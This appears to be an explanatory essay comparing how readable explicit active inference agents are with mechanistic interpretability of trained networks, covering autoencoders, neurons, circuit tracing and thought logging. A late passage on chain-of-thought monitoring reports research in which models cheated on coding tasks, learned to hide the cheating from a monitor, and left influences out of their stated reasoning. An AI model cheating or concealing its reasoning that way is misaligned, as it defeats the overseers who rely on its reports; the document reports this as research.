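The auditors assume that a fluent but wrong explanation would mislead a grid operator, but they acknowledge that they did not test this on any operators. They cite older research on automation bias, in which people accepted incorrect automated recommendations without looking for evidence against them.

The best-known experiments on transparent models had mixed results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some people saw the model's weights, and others saw only its output. Across preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice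 more closely. People who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

Proponents of explicit models tend to treat these abilities as one. The two-arm agent is easy to simulate, but to catch a mistake, a person has to think about the apartment or the garden itself, and in these experiments showing people the calculation seems to have distracted them from doing so. A linear model with two weights is much easier to understand than a set of transition arrays, so there is little reason to expect a smaller effect for an active inference agent.

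Written explanations carry a similar risk. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues report a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from the model. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or when the model gave sources. That makes the maze agent's second answer look worse than its first, because the agent had removed the inconsistencies that might have made a listener doubt its story.

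No published study seems to have tested whether people can read an active inference agent's model or how they respond to its explanations. The auditors suggest that even a test with ten participants, asked to pick out the corrupted explanations, would be informative. If each participant judged one explanation as corrupted or not, at least nine would have to be right to reject guessing at the usual 5 per cent level, because guessing would produce eight or more correct answers 5.5 per cent of the time.

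A more useful study would borrow the design of the apartment experiments. Half the participants would see the agent's beliefs, preferences and scores, and half would see only its actions. Everyone would predict the agent's next action, then see a case where one of its states is mislabeled, such as "rained" in the garden with the sprinkler. The first task would show whether people can follow the model, and the second would show whether following it helps them notice that it is wrong.

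## How does this compare with interpreting ordinary neural networks?

Anyone running a trained neural network can print every weight, record the value each unit computes for a given input, change any of these numbers and run the network again. An engineer with an explicit agent has the same access. But a hand-built agent also has named states, separate arrays for separate questions, and usually few enough entries for a person to go through. The one-weight network for the two-arm task has no named parts, but anyone can predict its output, so a network's opacity comes mostly from its size and from the lack of a guide to what its parts represent.

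Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. The review's method is to break the network into parts, describe what each part does and test the descriptions. The designer of an agent with an explicit generative model chooses and describes the parts before the agent runs, so an inspector only has to test the descriptions.

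Researchers can't shorten this work by assuming that networks solve problems the way people do. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that learned modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. It used a Fourier transform, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. Some image models identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

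### Breaking a network into parts

The obvious parts of an ordinary neural network to inspect are its neurons, the individual units of a layer. But researchers found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction across several neurons.

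Two neurons can represent three concepts. For example, "cat" could be the pair of activations (1, 0), "car" (−0.5, 0.87) and "rain" (−0.5, −0.87), which form three arrows 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow, adds the products and replaces a negative total with 0. If only a cat is present, the layer gets 1 for "cat" and 0 for the others. If a cat and a car are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the layer gets 0.5 for each. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but the first neuron can't be labelled with a single concept because all three change its activation.

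A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. In one common version it computes

$$f = \text{TopK}\left(W_{enc}(x - b)\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b$$

where x is the list of activations at one layer, the two matrices W and the offset b are learned, and TopK keeps the k largest entries of a list and sets the rest to zero. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. The list f is much longer than x, but only k of its entries, or features, are active at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

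Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. A year later, researchers identified over 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, according to The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*. Many of these features had clear subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Rwanda or sycophancy.

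Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how different teams used the method to decompose the same model and got different features, which is another case of the identifiability problem. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. In practical uses such as lie detection, the method generally did no better than simpler ones. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford University's website, reports a similar result on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, where autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

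Autoencoders also leave something out. Researchers can measure what is missing by replacing a language model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the model's average surprise at the next word or word fragment (token). *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

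An autoencoder's reconstruction is usually scored by the share of the loss it recovers, which understates the damage to the model's predictions. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.5 when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and rises to 12 when zeros replace them. The autoencoder has "recovered" 95 per cent of the loss, but the typical probability that the model gives to the right token has fallen from e^−2.0 = 0.135 to e^−2.5 = 0.082.

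### A score that random networks can pass

A good explanation of a feature should predict when the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether the usual scores for this reflect anything about what a network has learned. They trained autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

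They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model explain each one, then use the explanation to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models, and the gap was narrower for larger models. A control with a fresh random vector for every occurrence of a word scored near chance, so the test itself was working.

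Random networks can do well because they turn the same word into the same vector every time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "umbrella", and the explanation "the word umbrella" predicts its activation perfectly, though the network has learned nothing. However, Heap and colleagues found that in trained models the number of distinct tokens that activate a feature grows in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract, while in random models features stay tied to one or a few tokens.

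This is the neural counterpart of McDermott's renaming test. If a network can get a score without learning anything, that score is no evidence that anyone has understood what a trained network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a random baseline. Their own test is limited because they scored only 100 features per autoencoder, and the autoencoder for their largest model had 262,144 (64 × 4,096).

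Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to the field's difficulties by moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific safety problems, with experiments to show whether a method helps.

### Finding out whether the network uses a part

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. A probe for the reward's location on the one-weight network would be right 90 per cent of the time because the cue is right that often, even though the network holds no belief about the reward. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the network uses it.

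To show that, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. In causal tracing, for example, they manipulate parts of a network to find where it stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. According to The Decoder, they can then edit the model so that it places the tower in Rome, but the method is fragile, depends on the wording of the prompt and works only for individual cases.

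Circuit tracing follows a whole chain of steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a model with more readable approximations and drew graphs of which features drive which. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas came before the answer, Austin. When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This resembles overwriting the two-arm agent's belief, except that the researchers had to discover the variable first. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

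Because the readable approximation adds its own errors, some researchers have returned to studying the model's neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through them.

Another approach changes the network before training it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were small enough to follow, and their parts often matched natural concepts. These models come closest to the sparse factor graphs of active inference, although what each neuron represents is learned in training. Sparser weights also made the models less capable. Using larger models reduced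 this trade-off, but the team could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that disputes the main reason for using autoencoders. He argues that neurons looked polysemantic because early architectures had faults and the tools were weak, not because of superposition, an explanation he had helped to propose.

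Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes the neuron as a detector of pointy objects that also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further cases matter because a neuron's label is more trustworthy if it correctly predicts responses to images that nobody used to choose it.

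*New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregated news item on HeadTopics, reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. A reader who wants to know whether the network has recognised a cat would still need to look beyond this neuron.

He thinks most of the remaining untidiness comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related inputs as training goes on. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. A name that fitted the neuron early in training would have gone out of date, like the delivery robot's "quiet street". An explicit agent keeps counts that show this drift, but here a researcher has to watch the neuron during training.

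Each neuron can respond strongly in either direction, so Cammarata counts its positive and negative poles separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what is regarded as a single thing. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons (64 layers of 25,600), each with two poles, so between 66,000 and 131,000 poles would not yet be understood.

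In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. The older figure came from a different model, GPT-2 XL, and a different method. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, Cammarata's new estimate that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. But he changed the criterion as well as the tools, so part of the improvement may come from a more lenient test.

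Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer evidence from a newer model in the same family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, so most of its computation depends on a small share of strong activations.

AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, substituting predicted activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons.

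Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce mostly false positives if someone used a description to flag the passages that activate a rarely active neuron. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 10,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Among a million passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick about 50,000 others, so only about one in 500 of its picks would be correct.

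Tigges and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the essay's title suggests. They write that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their descriptions are most precise for strong activations, which the model depends on most.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

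Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports two further objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because they count different things. Naming a neuron is like naming a state in an active inference agent. The 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and a behaviour may depend on many neurons at once. The delivery robot had the same problem, because its 100 named states formed 3.2 million combinations. But in an explicit agent, A, B and the update rule specify how the states combine, so a program can calculate the effect of any combination, even if a person can't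 keep track of them all.

### A log of beliefs and goals

Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to determine its attitude towards them. A feature for "war" may be active because a model believes a war is happening, fears one or is planning one. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore proposes "propositional interpretability", which aims to find a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing something or wanting it to be true.

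The central project in Chalmers's proposal for interpretability is thought logging, which means recording a system's goals, beliefs and degrees of confidence (credences) over time. The Decoder reproduces his sample log for a chess program. For the two-arm agent, we can fill in each type of entry without further research.

| Entry | Chess program | Two-arm agent after a left cue |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To win the game | C gives "reward" a probability of 0.9 |
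| Belief about the means | With credence 0.8, moving the queen to f8 will win | With probability 0.9, going left will lead to the reward |
| Choice of means | To move the queen to f8 | G is 0 for left and 1.76 for right |
| Action | Moves the queen to f8 | Goes left |

Chalmers also describes extended logs that would record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it. The explicit agent's A, B and update rule would cover both. This is the strongest form of Albarracin and colleagues' claim, since researchers don't yet know how to extract such a log from a language model. According to The Decoder, causal tracing and probes identify only belief-like attitudes, and these methods are hard to generalise.

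Like Wilson and colleagues, Chalmers starts from Donald Davidson, who asked how an interpreter could infer a stranger's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. That interpreter, like the person watching the two fire alarms, cannot separate beliefs from preferences. David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the person, and Chalmers replaces those with a network's architecture, weights, activations and behaviour.

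Even with all these facts, the interpreter needs a rule for what an internal state means. Chalmers discusses the information principle, under which a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, and the use principle, under which its meaning depends on what it causes the system to do.

The principles give different answers for the rain agent in the garden with the sprinkler. Its state "rained" tracks whether either rain fell or the sprinkler ran, so that is its meaning by the information principle. But if the agent responds to the state by taking an umbrella, it uses the state as a sign of rain, so by the other principle the state means rain. A log entry of "it rained, credence 0.94" would be accurate by the second principle and wrong by the first. A modeler who labels the state "rained" chooses the second principle without justifying it.

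Chalmers accepts that complete logs are impossible in practice, because a system could have infinitely many attitudes. A discrete agent is easier to log in this respect too. If its hidden states form N combinations, there are at most 2^N distinct propositions about them, and the agent's joint belief gives a probability for each. In the garden with the sprinkler, N is 4, so there are 16 propositions. For the delivery robot, the number of propositions has nearly a million digits, but all their probabilities can be calculated from 3.2 million probabilities. An agent that keeps a separate belief for each factor gets some of the propositions' probabilities wrong.

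Many language models now write out their reasoning, the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a kind of log, and developers can use a second model to check it for signs of misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor caught more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs. But when they penalized a model during training for thoughts that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

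A chain of thought can be incomplete without any such penalty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, so developers can't assume that chain of thought will stay as useful from one model to the next.

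A language model's chain of thought is still better evidence than the explanations Parr and Pezzulo's maze agent gave after its moves. The model reads its earlier text as it writes, so that text helps produce the answer. But the model can also reach an answer without writing down what influenced it. The two-arm agent has to compute its belief before choosing an arm, because each arm's score depends on that belief.

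### The approaches side by side

| | Small explicit agent | Features or neurons of a trained network | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | The designer, in advance | A person or another AI system, afterwards | The model itself, in ordinary words |
| Completeness | Covers the whole model, but no cause that the designer left out | Leaves an unexplained remainder | Covers only what the model writes |
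| Causal test | Overwrite a belief or preference | Switch a part off or replace it | Edit the text and let the model continue |
| Largest demonstrations | Simple video games | Single neurons and circuits in large language models | Frontier models |
| Main cost | Building the model or learning its structure | Finding and describing millions of parts | Low, if developers avoid training against the monitor |
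| Effect on performance | The agent must do the task with a readable model | None, unless training forces the network to be sparse | The reasoning itself usually helps |

The case for explicit agents is weakest on performance. Studying a trained network doesn't reduce what it can do, but an explicit agent has to perform the task with the readable model itself. Designers have mostly shown that this works on mazes, small images and simple games. AXIOM was competitive with two neural agents on ten such games, though it lost to both on two of them. The renormalising model classified 95.1 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, while small neural networks passed 99 per cent long ago.

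Nobody knows whether an explicit agent would still be legible if it could do what a frontier language model does. AXIOM's largest version had 1.6 million parameters, and Qwen3-32B has about 20,000 times as many. An explicit agent of similar ability might need fewer parameters because its structure is sparse, but no one has built one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that their models became less capable as they became easier to follow, which gives some reason for pessimism.

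Small tasks also exaggerate the advantage of explicit agents, because a network that only has to choose between two arms is readable too. A fair test would compare an explicit agent with a network that does the same task equally well, and give people the same time to predict what each would do in a new situation. If the task is small, people studying the network should be able to use probes and circuit tracing, which are most likely to work at that scale.

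Supporters of readable designs reply that methods applied after training can never guarantee that nothing has been missed. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* makes this argument for generative interpretability, and Nanda's doubts about neurons are similar. Even a small gap can matter. If 3 per cent of a network's neuron poles are unexplained and a harmful behaviour depends on 20 randomly chosen poles, the chance that at least one is unexplained is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent.

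A small active inference agent with an explicit generative model can be inspected directly, because an inspector can list every number that affects its action. That list can still omit a real cause of what the agent observes, such as a sprinkler that wets the grass when the model includes only rain. It also explains the action only if the program matches the published equations. Direct inspection doesn't extend to the latents of a deep active inference agent, which require the same probes and interventions as other neural networks.

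### Beliefs inside a transformer

The two traditions have also begun to study the same object. A transformer that predicts the next token well may need to keep track of the hidden states behind the data, and in simple cases one can see why. In the rain agent's world, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, and the air is humid with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 otherwise. If b is the belief that it rained today, the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.2 + 0.6b, and the probability of humid air tomorrow is

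$$p = 0.1 + 0.8\,(0.2 + 0.6\,b) = 0.26 + 0.48\,b$$

After a humid day and a dry one, b is 0.17 and p is 0.34. An observer can solve for b from the output of any system that gives the right p at every step, whatever its design.

With more hidden states, one prediction no longer determines the whole belief, so a network might not represent all of it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained transformers on sequences from processes with known hidden states and calculated the belief that Bayes' rule gives after each sequence. For a process with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal pattern. A linear map from the transformer's activations to the triangle reproduced the pattern. For another process, the activations differed between beliefs even when those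 beliefs led to the same prediction for the next token.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, studied how transformers arrive at such beliefs. They found that transformers perform a constrained form of Bayesian updating, because attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, processes those tokens in parallel rather than one after another. Like the mean-field approximation in a discrete agent, this architectural constraint limits which beliefs the system can compute.

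The researchers wrote the process used in these experiments, so they knew its hidden states and could calculate which beliefs to look for. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. An engineer could still write an A and a B array for a narrow subject, compute the beliefs that follow, and check whether a network's activations contain them. If they did, overwriting one of those beliefs and watching the network's predictions would show whether the network uses it.
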